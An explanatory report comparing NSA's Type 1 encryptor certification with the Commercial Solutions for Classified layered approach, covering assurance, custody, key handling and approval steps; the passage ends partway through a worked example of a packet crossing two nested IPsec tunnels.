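# NSA Type 1 certification and Commercial Solutions for Classified compared as assurance models

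## What it means to approve equipment for classified information

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two ways of approving equipment to encrypt the government's classified information. It certifies some purpose-built encryptors as complete devices, which many people still call by their older official name, Type 1. It also accepts ordinary commercial products under a program called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), provided that the customer nests one product's encryption inside another's.

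Suppose an agency has two offices, each with a network that holds Secret information, and the only practical link between them is the public internet. The agency can buy an NSA-certified encryptor for each end of the link. Or it can install two commercial devices at each end, each of which adds a layer of encryption to every message before it leaves the building. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes the second arrangement as two nested, independent tunnels, where a tunnel is an encrypted path across a network that the customer need not trust. An eavesdropper on the internet would have to break the outer tunnel and then separately break the inner one.

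The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) is an interagency body that sets security rules for classified networks. Under its glossary of official terms, a layered commercial solution that NSA has approved may take the place of a single certified government product (CNSS, 2015). NSA's briefing *Commercial Solutions for Classified* quotes an internal policy that requires the agency's own organizations to consider a layered commercial solution before any other option.

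The same choice arises for hardware that would enforce rules on AI chips, such as a proposed "guarantee processor" that would sit between a chip and the outside world. Someone would have to decide whether to trust one purpose-built device that has been fully examined, or two ordinary devices because an attacker would have to defeat both.

### Assurance

An approval gives the buyer assurance, which is justified confidence that the device does what its maker claims and nothing harmful besides. Official definitions of assurance have shifted a little over the years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the civilian government, keeps a collection of them. An older entry defines assurance as a "measure of confidence" that a system's features and procedures enforce its security policy. The 2015 CNSS definition is "grounds for confidence"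 that the intended controls work. The change matters somewhat because a measure of confidence could be a score or a grade, whereas grounds are reasons that a second person can inspect and reject.

Both definitions concern intended controls. The second half of the working definition, "nothing harmful besides", is harder to support. An encryptor can encrypt every message correctly and still leak its secret key through a faint radio signal, or respond to a hidden command that a dishonest engineer left in the chip. Tests of the listed features will miss both. To gain confidence that such flaws are absent, an evaluator has to examine other things, such as the circuit design, the source code or the factory.

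CNSS calls the finished product of this work an "assurance case", a structured set of arguments, with evidence, that a system satisfies specific claims. The claims have to be specific because good evidence for one may be useless for another. For example, evidence that an eavesdropper on the internet cannot read the traffic may be useless for showing that the link keeps working during an attack.

The two NSA models differ largely in their grounds for approval. Approval of a Type 1 device rests mainly on a close examination of that device. Approval of a CSfC solution rests on a more limited examination of each product, plus an argument that one flaw is unlikely to compromise both layers. That argument can be wrong even when every individual test result is correct.

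### Four acts that people call certification

"Certification" has a fairly narrow official meaning. CNSS defines it as a comprehensive evaluation of how far a component's design and implementation meet specified security requirements. In ordinary use, the word covers at least four separate acts, which different people perform at different times.

Product testing comes closest to the official definition. A laboratory checks a product, such as a gateway that creates encrypted tunnels, against a written list of requirements. The laboratory does not need to know who will buy the gateway or what data will pass through it. Because the result depends only on the list, a product can meet every requirement and still have a weakness that nobody thought to write a requirement for.

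Design approval concerns the arrangement of products. For CSfC, NSA publishes designs in capability packages, each covering one kind of use, such as linking fixed sites or connecting mobile devices. This step is separate because tested products can still be combined badly. For example, a customer could place two copies of the same tested gateway in a row and give both the same administrator password. The second gateway would add very little protection, even though both had passed their tests. With a Type 1 encryptor, the first two acts largely merge because a single device supplies all the approved encryption.

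An authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk. NSA's handbook describes this official as the person with authority to assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. Government documents used to call this act "accreditation", but CNSS now marks that word as a candidate for deletion in favor of "authorization". The official judges one installation and its mission. In the briefing, NSA tells officials that its acknowledgment of a CSfC solution is just one of the items to weigh, along with others such as the configuration of the surrounding computers, patching arrangements, acceptance tests and user training. Two officials could reasonably reach opposite decisions about identical equipment because one runs a guarded headquarters and the other a truck near a front line.

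Approval also involves custody of the equipment. Under the CNSS definition of accountability, a named individual safeguards the equipment and its keys, and answers to proper authority for their loss or misuse. A central office keeps records of the accountable items, and a numeric code on each type of item sets the minimum accounting it needs. Unclassified equipment that is subject to these controls is called a controlled cryptographic item. CNSS classes a breach of procedure that does not endanger an item's integrity as an "administrative incident", which calls for correction but is not a reportable security incident. Custody preserves the value of the earlier evidence, since a test shows little about a device that somebody has opened since.

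These acts do not imply one another. A product on NSA's public components list, for example, has passed its tests, and its vendor has signed an agreement with NSA. It still may not carry Secret traffic until a customer has built it into a design that NSA approves and an authorizing official has signed for the result. (A digital certificate, the signed file with which one computer proves its identity to another, is a different thing from all four, although the same engineers use both words daily.)

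### Classification levels, keys, and red and black data

The United States classifies information at three levels, based on the harm expected from its disclosure. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526*, information is Top Secret if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Secret requires serious damage, as it did under the previous order, the White House's *Executive Order 13292*. Confidential, the lowest level, requires only damage. ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, still treated Executive Order 13526 as the governing text in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

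In the handbook, NSA defines a network's security level as its classification together with its compartments (groups of information that only named people may see) and any limits on onward sharing. Two networks with the same classification can therefore have different security levels. A design for linking sites connects networks at the same security level. Moving data between different levels requires a cross-domain solution, which is a different kind of equipment with its own rules.

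Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to turn readable data, or plaintext, into unreadable ciphertext. The method can be public. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government approves for protecting electronic data, is a published algorithm, and its protection depends on the secrecy of the key that both ends share. Public-key cryptography uses a related pair of keys, one published and the other kept secret by the owner. Two gateways can use such pairs to check each other's identity and agree on a fresh shared key, even while someone records all their traffic. Because a sound algorithm can't protect data once its key is exposed, an evaluator has to study how a device creates, stores and erases its keys as carefully as how it encrypts.

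Engineers call the data on an encryptor's plaintext side red and the data on its ciphertext side black. Red data needs guards, locked rooms and cleared staff, while black data can cross a network that outsiders control. An encryptor's worst failures are passing red data unencrypted to the black side and leaking its key. CSfC uses two encryptors in a row, and the region between them, where data has one layer of encryption, is called gray. In the two-office example, a message is red on the employee's desk, gray after the inner device and black after the outer one, and the order reverses at the other end.

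Layering also works for stored data. NSA's design for laptops and similar devices encrypts the data in two independent layers. The claimed protection applies only while the device is off or no user has logged in.

### Where NSA's authority comes from and where it stops

NSA can require its approval only for national security systems. Congress's definition, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), covers information systems used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf, if they serve one of several purposes: intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, weapons, or another function critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if it handles classified information. The Department of Energy's page *National Security System* gives an exception for routine business such as payroll,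 finance and logistics. The exception applies only to the "critical to a mission" category, so a payroll system containing classified records would still be a national security system.

For 36 years the agency's role was based on National Security Directive 42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The directive made NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems, responsible for reviewing and approving all standards, techniques, systems and equipment related to their security, and for running a technical center to evaluate and certify them. It also set up a committee with 21 voting seats, the forerunner of CNSS. The complete text has never been public. In 1992 the National Security Council released part of it in response to a freedom of information request and withheld the rest as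 classified.

President Trump rescinded the directive on June 12, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), so older accounts that trace NSA's authority to it are out of date. Much of its substance survives. NSA's director is still National Manager and is now also the "cryptologic authority" for national security systems, with power to evaluate and approve "techniques, systems, products, solutions, and equipment". The corresponding line in the 1990 text did not include "products" or "solutions". These words fit a single encryptor and a layered commercial arrangement equally well, although NSA had been approving both for years under the older text. The National Manager can also issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system, which would presumably include disconnecting a faulty encryptor.

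The memorandum changed CNSS more. The committee now has four members, who represent the Department of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must obey its directives. CNSS Policy 15 sets the commercial cryptographic standard, and the White House confirmed that it or a successor will continue to do so. According to NSA's briefing, which predates the memorandum, Policy 7 contains the overall requirements for CSfC, and Policy 11 requires independent evaluation of commercial security products. The president ordered a review of every existing CNSS policy, which National Law Review (2026) dated to September 10, 2026, with a further 90 days after the review to rescind or harmonize policies as needed. Anyone who relies on the exact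 wording of Policies 7 and 11 should therefore check for newer versions.

The 1990 directive expressly withheld any authority over the security of systems other than national security systems. The 2026 memorandum has much the same effect because it gives the National Manager powers over national security systems, adopts the statutory definition and leaves existing law in force. A bank may therefore ignore NSA's approvals. On this reading, a company that runs AI chips in its own data center for its own customers may also ignore them, unless some other law or a contract requires it to comply. If the company operates the same chips for an agency's intelligence work, they become part of a national security system and NSA's rules apply. NSA has no authority over foreign governments, but the National Manager can make agreements with them and, where appropriate, supply them with equipment.

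### The public standards behind commercial products

Vendors of commercial products bring NSA evidence from public testing schemes. The Common Criteria is an international framework for specifying what a product's security features must do and how thoroughly an evaluator must check them. A protection profile applies that framework to one class of products, such as tunnel gateways, so that every vendor faces the same public requirements.

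The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US Common Criteria scheme. It develops protection profiles, oversees evaluations by commercial laboratories, and represents the United States in the arrangement under which member countries recognize each other's certificates.

FIPS 140-3, a federal standard from NIST, covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product that holds the keys and performs the encryption. Vendors need both a NIAP certification and a FIPS certification to get on NSA's components list. The two overlap in places, but the NIAP evaluation would mainly cover flaws such as a gateway that lets an administrator in without a password, and the FIPS evaluation those such as a module that fails to erase its old keys.

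## How Type 1 certification examines a single encryptor

CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010) defines a Type 1 product as cryptographic equipment, or an assembly or component, that NSA has "classified or certified" for encrypting and decrypting classified and sensitive national security information "when appropriately keyed". Its developers follow "established NSA business processes" and use NSA-approved algorithms. Agencies use it on systems that need the most stringent protection.

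Most of this definition describes how a product comes to be approved. It does not specify how long the housing must resist a drill or how faint the device's radio leakage must be, so an independent laboratory could not test an encryptor against it. The words "when appropriately keyed" make the approval apply to a device and its key together.

The same glossary defined three lower types. NSA certified Type 2 products for sensitive but unclassified national security information. Type 3 products met ordinary commercial standards and contained NIST-approved cryptography or had passed a NIAP evaluation. Type 4 products were commercial goods that neither NSA nor NIST had certified for any government use. CNSS had already marked all four definitions as candidates for deletion, and it left the Type 1 entry out of the April 2015 edition.

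No single term replaced "Type 1". CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) mostly uses "NSA-approved", or "certified" for a government-developed product. It sorts equipment by how people must handle it: as classified equipment, as a controlled cryptographic item (CCI), or as a Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP), the category with the lightest rules. Vendors kept the old name. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes the TACLANE family of network encryptors, still describes its products as Type 1 in *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption*.

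### HAIPE, the common design for network encryptors

A TACLANE is a High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE) that sits between a red network and a black one. When a computer on the red side sends a packet, the TACLANE encrypts it, wraps the result in a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the far end, and sends it across the black network. The receiving encryptor unwraps and decrypts it.

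CNSS's *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE)* (2007) required agencies buying internet encryptors for national security systems after September 2008 to choose ones that met version 3 of the HAIPE specification. CNSS wanted to end dependence on a single vendor's incompatible equipment. The specification therefore covers how the devices exchange encrypted traffic, how administrators manage them over a network, and how they connect to the government's key supply. It contains no requirements for implementation, environment or performance. Two devices could both meet it and exchange messages even if one had a badly built random number generator. NSA has to certify a HAIPE device's security as well as its ability to work with other devices.

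### The five areas of examination

According to public accounts, Type 1 certification covers five areas: cryptographic security, functional security, tamper resistance, unwanted emissions, and the security of manufacture and distribution. These resemble the parts of the government's broader concept of communications security (COMSEC). DSCA, the Defense Department agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments, divides COMSEC into cryptographic, transmission, emissions and physical security.

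NSA's test methods are classified. The examples below come from ordinary engineering. They show what a thorough evaluator would have to look for, which may differ from NSA's checklist.

Cryptographic security covers the algorithms and the way the device uses them. A sound algorithm can fail completely through one careless detail. HAIPE version 3, for example, has a mode based on the Advanced Encryption Standard and Galois/Counter Mode, a public method for applying that algorithm to many messages. The device uses its key and a starting number to generate a stream of random-looking bits, S. It then combines S with the plaintext P by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, to give the ciphertext:

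C = P ⊕ S

The starting number must never repeat under the same key. If it does, two messages share the same S, and an eavesdropper can combine their ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Suppose that an encryptor keeps its running count in memory that is erased in a power cut, then restarts from zero with the old key. It would repeat the same secret keystream, and combining two messages encrypted with that keystream cancels it out. Anyone who can guess part of one message can then read the same part of the other. The device would still pass every bench test run with steady power. An evaluator with the circuit diagram and source code can see where the device stores the count and ask what happens after the power returns.

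Functional security covers the rest of the device's behavior, above all the requirement that red data never accidentally reach the black side unencrypted. A failed part could stop the encryption while packets continue to flow. Designers therefore add what CNSS calls a cryptographic alarm, a circuit that detects faults in the encryption and may block transmission. To test the alarm, an evaluator has to cause a fault, and needs access to the design to know which part to break.

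Some information crosses from red to black on purpose. HAIPE version 3 lets certain packet labels bypass encryption so that the outside network can give urgent traffic priority. One of these is the flow label in IPv6 packets. If the encryptor copied it unchanged, a hostile program on the red network could hide 20 bits of stolen information in every packet, enough to leak a 32-character password in 13 packets. Such a misused path is called a covert channel. A test of the encryption would miss the leak because every packet would be correctly encrypted. The evaluator therefore has to know which bits the device copies and how it limits their values.

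Tamper resistance matters when somebody else gets hold of the device. An attacker may try to extract the key or a secret algorithm, or may alter the encryptor and return it to its owner. The usual defenses are seals, sensors and a circuit that erases (zeroizes) the keys. An attacker can practice on several stolen units, so an evaluator with a deadline and only one or two units needs the drawings to compensate. They show, for instance, whether a drill could pass between two sensors, or whether the erasing circuit still has power after the battery is removed.

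The government calls unwanted emissions TEMPEST. A current that carries red data inside the housing can induce a faint copy of itself in the black cable or the power cord, or radiate through the air. CNSS describes three levels of TEMPEST certification, with Level I for the tightest containment of classified signals. Engineers can measure emissions from outside the box, but recognizing a weak signal in a lot of noise is much easier if they know which wires carry red data and at what speed.

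Even if these findings are correct for a prototype, they may not hold for every production unit, because a supplier could substitute a chip or someone could open the crate on the way to the customer. Examining manufacture and distribution guards against such supply chain attacks. This examination depends on the approved design, because an inspector cannot spot an unauthorized part without a record of the authorized ones. The government also has a "trusted foundry" category for chip factories with stronger safeguards. Its handling rules for contractors cover unfinished controlled items, including breakage and scrap.

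How strict NSA is in each area is largely unknown outside the cleared community. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), a set of papers from a company that builds military storage systems around other firms' encryptors, describes the Type 1 requirements as very strict and classified. The public record covers the definition, the HAIPE policy, the contracting steps and many of the custody rules, but not the pass marks for the five areas. People without the right clearance therefore cannot examine the full grounds for confidence in a Type 1 product and must rely on NSA's reputation and the fact that it certified the product.

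### From an agreement with NSA to controlled production

The best public description of the path is NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page that the agency last revised in 2012. It has ten steps:

1. The vendor contacts NSA's business office.
2. NSA sends a product questionnaire.
3. The vendor completes it.
4. The parties establish whether there is a business case.
5. The vendor submits a detailed proposal.
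6. NSA reviews the proposal's technology and market.
7. NSA accepts the product into the program.
8. NSA and the vendor sign a legal agreement.
9. They take part in a security evaluation.
10. NSA certifies the security of the product.

Eight of the ten steps come before the evaluation. NSA said it was selective because it had limited resources and wanted to use them for products that would make good, inexpensive secure communications widely available to the government. It measured each proposal against national needs, so even an excellent encryptor would presumably not have reached the evaluation if no agency wanted it.

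In a second route, the User Partnership Program, a government customer contracts and pays for the development. NSA works with the customer's program manager to set the security requirements and specifications, evaluates the product against them, and authorizes it only for its intended application. An encryptor authorized for one aircraft, for example, is not automatically approved for a ground station, where an enemy might have different opportunities to reach it.

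The requirements therefore exist before the examination begins, and the vendor has to build to them. Unlike testing a finished product, this allows problems to be fixed during design. If a reviewer finds early on that the red and black circuits share a power supply, the designers can separate them before the factory makes anything. The public steps describe all of this only as "a security evaluation", so we can only infer the number, order and depth of the design reviews.

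Certification sets rules for using a product as well as approving it. For a CHVP, the approval is a letter signed by NSA's director of information assurance, and the rules are in an "operational security doctrine" specific to that product. CNSS requires users to comply with both. Operating a certified encryptor contrary to its doctrine puts it outside the terms of its approval, even if the device itself is unchanged.

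NSA's control continues into production. Under NSA's *Certified Product Sales and Support*, a vendor whose contract with NSA covers a fixed quantity needs a further agreement to make more units and sell them directly. Buyers must be government departments, agencies or other qualified purchasers. The 2010 glossary also describes a traditional program in which NSA is the central buyer and must approve any change to the security equipment. Like the examination of the factory, these controls keep the units in the field close to the one NSA examined and give NSA a rough record of who has them.

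### Secret and public algorithms

A Type 1 device can use classified or public algorithms. CNSS defines Suite A as a set of classified algorithms for "some categories of restricted mission critical information". Suite B consisted of public algorithms suitable for both classified and unclassified information, and for communicating with allies. Its successor is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA).

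According to Curtiss-Wright, only CCI devices may contain Suite A, and CSfC products may not use it. The suite's membership is not officially public, but the company lists names believed to belong to it, including BATON, MEDLEY and FIREFLY. Most vendors do not say which algorithms a Type 1 device contains. Some Type 1 devices, including some CCI ones, use the public suite.

A secret algorithm gives an enemy less to work with, but it limits review to people with clearances, and the algorithm as well as the key must stay secret if a device is captured. Unlike a key, which can be short-lived, an algorithm stays in service for years across thousands of units. If an enemy recovers it from one encryptor, changing the keys will not make it secret again. An encryptor that uses a public algorithm and holds no key contains much less that an enemy would want, although its design may still be sensitive.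 This largely explains why custody rules can be lighter for some devices than for others.

### One TACLANE from certification to loss

The KG-175N, or TACLANE-Nano, is a small HAIPE encryptor. Suppose that an Army unit installs one in a truck to link it with headquarters.

NSA has to certify the KG-175N before it can be used for classified traffic. The agency's findings are not public, so a buyer can see the outcome and the HAIPE specification but no test report. The vendor, General Dynamics Mission Systems, lists the KG-175N as a controlled cryptographic item (CCI) and attributes a "trusted supply chain" to it in a sales comparison with commercial products.

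The encryptor arrives without a key and is unclassified in that state, but it still enters a COMSEC account. In CNSS terms, the account's manager is the accountable individual, and auditors compare the account's records with its physical inventory. A Department of Defense instruction (2008) allowed the department's organizations to track CCIs in the central COMSEC system, an equivalent system, or a combination of the two, but required them to track classified devices and unencrypted keys in the central system.

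The truck's encryptor then needs a key. NSA runs a central facility that generates keys and electronically replaces them for customers around the world, and military sites also generate some. The key goes to the unit's local account, and an authorized user carries it to the truck in a portable device and loads it into the encryptor. In the simplest arrangement, headquarters has already received the same key. Once loaded, the encryptor must be protected at the same classification level as the key.

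Some encryptors also have a cryptographic ignition key, a removable device that unlocks the secure mode. When the user removes it, the equipment officially counts as unkeyed, although the secret may still be stored inside in a protected form. This reduces the risk of leaving an encryptor in a parked truck overnight, provided that the ignition key is kept elsewhere.

If the enemy is about to capture the truck, the crew zeroizes the encryptor if they have time. Otherwise, they report the loss as a COMSEC incident, and investigators determine whether it has jeopardized any information. The official in charge of that group of encryptors can order all the remaining stations to replace the key early. After the change, the captured device can no longer join the network or read new traffic, even if its tamper protection fails.

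Replacing the key does not protect messages the enemy has already recorded. If the stations have shared one key since Monday and the enemy extracts it on Thursday, up to four days of traffic may be readable. Each key therefore has a fixed life, called a cryptoperiod. A shorter cryptoperiod exposes fewer messages but requires the account managers to deliver more keys.

### Why one layer is enough

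Curtiss-Wright and General Dynamics Mission Systems both note that Type 1 devices need only one layer of encryption. The devices don't need a stronger algorithm for this, since some use the same public algorithms as commercial products. In both models, the main worry is usually a mistake in the surrounding hardware and software, such as the repeated starting number described above, rather than a direct attack on a sound algorithm.

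NSA accepts a single layer because it has had the chance to look for those mistakes from the inside, and because the device has its own alarms and checks against some of the failures that remain. This is a judgment, and no published failure rate supports it. If a commercial product had a 1 in 10 chance of containing a serious flaw that its evaluators had missed, two such products with independent flaws would have a 1 in 100 chance of both being flawed. To do equally well, a single device would have to be ten times less likely than either product to contain such a flaw. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the close examination when there is no second layer to protect against what it misses.

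Part of the assurance also comes from outside the encryptor, as the 2010 definitions make fairly clear for keys. A Type 1 key is generated and distributed "under the auspices of NSA", while a Type 3 key is for unclassified information "even if used in a Type 1 or Type 2 product". The same encryptor can therefore be approved for Secret traffic with one key and not with another. A government-supplied key removes the risk that a user will choose a guessable one, and it lets the government decide which devices can communicate with each other.

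Government-supplied keys commonly support Type 1 assurance, but some designs do without them. Curtiss-Wright reports that one Type 1 storage encryptor, the KG-204, takes classified keys from NSA, while another, the DAR-400E, generates its keys internally. Evaluators therefore have to place more weight on the DAR-400E's own random number generator.

Custody is easier to underrate because it looks like paperwork. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a published version of a Defense Department security checklist, rates improper handling or storage of COMSEC material as a high-severity finding, citing the risk of loss or compromise of classified devices, classified keys or unclassified CCIs. An inspector can fail a site on this point even when all its encryptors work properly.

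How much each part contributes depends on the attacker. Custody helps very little against an eavesdropper on the internet, because accounting procedures can't repair a flaw that an enemy can exploit from the black network. Protection there depends almost entirely on the design and the key. Custody may help more than the tamper sensors do against a dishonest technician who has an hour alone in the equipment room, because it limits who gets that access and records it.

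### What the CHVP leaves out

The CHVP category shows which parts of this arrangement NSA is willing to relax. CNSS created it in 2012 for products that need NSA's approval but impose less administrative work than CCIs. A CHVP contains only unclassified components and algorithms, and without a usable key it is neither classified nor a CCI. General Dynamics Mission Systems sells the TACLANE-C175N, a CHVP variant of the KG-175N, and cites a 2019 revision of the CNSS instruction for its handling. The rules below come from the 2012 text.

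| | Controlled cryptographic item | Cryptographic High Value Product |
|---|---|---|
| Highest classification | Top Secret, if NSA has approved the equipment for it | Secret |
| Algorithms | Secret or public | Public only |
| Equipment without a usable key | A COMSEC account or equivalent system tracks it | The owner protects it like a valuable computer or military radio |
| Equipment with a classified key | Protection matches the key | Protection matches the key |

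The relaxed rules apply mostly to unkeyed CHVPs. An organization can record them in its ordinary property system and ship them as it would ship computers, in tamper-evident packaging. Any ignition key or PIN must travel separately. When an organization loses an unkeyed CHVP, its department's own security authority takes administrative action and does not have to report the loss to NSA.

Loading a key restores most of the strict controls. For national security systems, the key must come from NSA or an NSA-approved source, and anyone who handles it unencrypted needs the right clearance. The loss of a keyed CHVP is reported to NSA's director, the authority managing the keys, and two other security offices. If a device breaks down and nobody can confirm that it erased its key, users must treat it as though it still holds the key. Firm evidence of tampering is reported to NSA even if the device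 is unkeyed, while reports of possible tampering stay within the department.

These lighter rules allow uses that would be awkward for a CCI. For example, a federal agency can sponsor a state police force or a hospital to use a CHVP, and load the key itself if the recipient has no authority to do so. General Dynamics Mission Systems recommends its model for unmanned equipment and for work with coalition partners, although foreign governments must still complete a formal release process before buying one for classified information.

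Whether a CHVP is a Type 1 product depends on which part of the old definition is emphasized. Both vendors treat it as one. The C175N fits the definition fairly well because NSA certified it for classified data, it uses approved algorithms, and its maker states that it went through NSA's high-assurance development process. The category as a whole fits less well because CNSS also admits commercial off-the-shelf products that NSA has approved, and their makers may not have followed NSA's development process from the start. A device that must never protect Top Secret information is also a doubtful match for "the most stringent protection mechanisms".

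A CHVP may protect information only up to Secret. A user who accidentally loads a Top Secret key has to zeroize the device immediately and file an incident report. A CHVP may also communicate only with other NSA-approved devices, so an agency can't pair it with an unapproved commercial gateway.

CNSS gives no reason for the Secret limit. Public algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain it, since some CCI devices use them too. The lighter tracking of unkeyed encryptors is a more plausible reason. An adversary who can reach an encryptor in an ordinary storeroom could alter it before anyone loads the next key, and the government may be unwilling to rely on packaging and tamper sensors to reveal the change when the encryptor will protect Top Secret information.

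## How Commercial Solutions for Classified approves two commercial products used together

NSA approves a CHVP to protect Secret traffic on its own. Under CSfC, no single commercial product may protect classified data, but two may do so together if the customer nests one inside the other and configures both properly. If a technician removes the outer gateway, even for an afternoon, the classified traffic has to stop because the inner gateway is not approved to protect it alone.

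According to NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the program is founded on the principle that two commercial products used together can provide "adequate protection". NSA does not publicly rank that protection against what government equipment provides. When asked about their relative security, it answers that it uses both and looks first to CSfC.

### How CSfC became the first option

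CSfC dates from around 2012. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, a web page from that year, attributes the program to customers' demand for immediate use of the most modern commercial hardware and software. Type 1 certification was a poor match for products like smartphones, because it requires a business case, a proposal and a legal agreement before the evaluation begins, and manufacturers replace such products every year or so.

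CNSS's *NSA-Approved Commercial Solution Guidance* (June 6, 2012) gave the new arrangement an official name. Agencies had been seeking out Type 1 products because these counted as "NSA approved", and the memorandum gave them a second kind of approval. It defined an NSA-Approved Commercial Solution as several commercial products in a layered configuration that meets the security requirements of a particular use. Much as in CSfC today, NSA would supply the documentation, the agency would follow it, and the authorizing official would make sure the agency did so. Ten weeks later, NSA published a design for linking sites, the *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), which was the forerunner of the current Multi-Site Connectivity package.

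At first the commercial route was permitted but not preferred. CNSS Policy 11, dated June 2013, then established a preference for layered commercial products, and Policy 7, dated December 2015, set minimum rules for using them. AIwire (2016) reported a directive under which NSA's information assurance staff would "look first to commercial technology", although they would continue to use equipment from government contractors. NSA policy now makes CSfC the first option to consider.

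An agency can consider CSfC and reject it. NSA states that CSfC has not replaced Type 1 and that NSA still supports customers whose needs only government equipment can meet. NSA also says a customer may be able to replace the TACLANEs in its local buildings with a CSfC solution, depending on the requirements, the authorizing official and other factors.

### Approving a product

A vendor that wants to sell a tunnel gateway for CSfC builds it to the public protection profile for that class of product and pays a commercial laboratory to test it. NIAP assesses the laboratory's results and, if the product complies exactly, issues a certificate. Once the vendor has this certificate and a FIPS certificate, it completes a questionnaire for NSA and signs a memorandum of agreement promising to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NSA then adds the gateway to the components list. Under Policy 7, customers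 may choose only from this list.

A NIAP certificate does not always make a product eligible for CSfC. Protection profiles contain some requirements that vendors can select or leave out, and for certain technologies NSA requires particular selections. Two gateways could both hold NIAP certificates while only one qualifies for CSfC, because the other's vendor left out an optional feature that NSA requires.

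This differs from Type 1 in who sets the requirements and how deeply the product is examined. A protection profile includes the test activities, so a second laboratory could repeat the work and should get the same result. Vendors can join the technical communities that help write the profiles. They know the technology well but have a reason to resist requirements that would be expensive to meet. NSA says the profiles do not use its Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive, a set of requirements associated with government-developed equipment.

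Open-source software can also qualify. It may have no vendor to sign an agreement, so NSA asks for a responsible sponsor, an approved evaluation plan, and a plan for updates and patches. The sponsor requirement suggests how much approval depends on future maintenance, since the test result covers only one version of the product and NSA wants to know who will fix later ones.

### Approving a design

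NSA's second approval covers the way the products fit together. A capability package names no vendors. It gives a reference design, configuration requirements and restrictions on which products a customer may combine. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists five:

| Package | Current version | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Access | 2.8.0, March 2026 | Phones and laptops that connect to a classified network from outside |
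| Campus WLAN | 3.2.0, March 2026 | Classified Wi-Fi within controlled spaces |
| Multi-Site Connectivity | 1.3.0, March 2026 | Links between networks at the same security level |
| Data at Rest | 5.1.0, March 2026 | Stored data on a device that is off or has no user logged in |
| Tactical | 1.0.0, July 2024 | Portable network equipment near a battlefield |

Separate annexes cover matters that several packages share, such as keys, continuous monitoring and Wi-Fi intrusion detection. NSA also maps each package's requirements to the government's standard security controls, so an authorizing official can see which controls the design already meets.

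Some requirements have a "threshold" version, which a customer has to meet, and a better "objective" version, which may become the threshold in a later edition. NSA uses objective requirements to show customers and vendors how it expects the rules to change. In March 2026, for example, it added quantum-resistant algorithms to several packages as objective requirements.

Policy 7 requires the Deputy National Manager, a senior official responsible for national security systems, to approve every package. By approving a package, this official accepts the risk inherent in its design. The customer's authorizing official is responsible for making the installation comply and keeping it compliant. For example, the Deputy National Manager accepts the risk that an attacker will exploit a design flaw in a fully compliant installation, but the customer is responsible if an attacker gets in because a technician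 never changed a default password.

Every package has a classified risk assessment. US government customers with suitable clearances can download it from the government's classified networks or request a copy. An outside company that helps build the installation must have access to a secure facility to receive it. The public can therefore read what NSA requires of a CSfC design but not NSA's full account of what could still go wrong. For Type 1, even the criteria a product must meet are secret. Outsiders can look for errors in CSfC's published designs, but they must still trust NSA's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

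### Approving an installation

The third approval applies to one customer's equipment in one place. NSA encourages customers to contact it before finalizing a design or buying anything. It also recommends hiring a trusted integrator, a company NSA has vetted to assemble CSfC solutions. Hiring one is optional, and integrators do not approve anything.

After building and testing the solution, the customer fills in a compliance checklist and submits it with network diagrams, test results and other documents, including a plan for keeping the system running in an emergency. NSA offers to review a draft of these documents before the authorizing official signs. By signing, the official asserts that the installation complies with the capability package and accepts the risk of fielding it. NSA then checks the documents and sends a letter acknowledging the registration.

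If a site cannot meet a requirement, its organization can request a deviation. A small ship, for example, might have only one qualified administrator when the package calls for two. According to NSA, the request goes to a Deviation Review Board, then to a technical advisory council, and finally to a decision-maker the handbook calls "CSD Alpha 1". If NSA agrees, it signs an approval for the deviation, which the authorizing official acknowledges when signing the registration form.

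A registered solution may therefore meet every requirement in its package, or all but those for which NSA has accepted an exception. Registration alone does not show which, so a second agency planning to send its own secrets over the ship's link would need to ask.

The acknowledgment normally lasts for one year. To renew it, the customer must register again under the latest version of the package. For temporary installations, such as those for a military exercise, NSA sets the period case by case. A customer must also notify NSA if it changes the installation in a way that no longer conforms.

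These steps are mostly paperwork. Under the published process, NSA verifies compliance from documents the customer submits and does not routinely visit to inspect the equipment. A Type 1 evaluator handles the encryptor itself. For CSfC, laboratory staff handle the products and the customer's staff handle the finished system, so most of what NSA knows about a particular installation comes from the people who run it.

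### One packet from red to black and back

Suppose the agency with two offices chooses CSfC to link them over the internet, and an analyst in one office sends a 1,000-byte packet to a server in the other. The agency has followed version 1.3.0 of the Multi-Site Connectivity package and chosen IPsec, a public family of standards for encrypting internet packets, for both layers. A virtual private network (VPN) gateway is a device that can apply IPsec to all the traffic passing through it.

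The two outer gateways first set up a tunnel by checking each other's certificates and agreeing on keys. The two inner gateways then set up their own tunnel in the same way, with their negotiation carried inside the outer tunnel, so an attacker on the internet cannot contact an inner gateway without getting past an outer one.

The packet then makes the following journey. The sizes assume the Advanced Encryption Standard in Galois/Counter Mode and ordinary IPv4 addresses.

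1. On the red network, the packet is readable and carries the server's address. Its size is 1,000 bytes.
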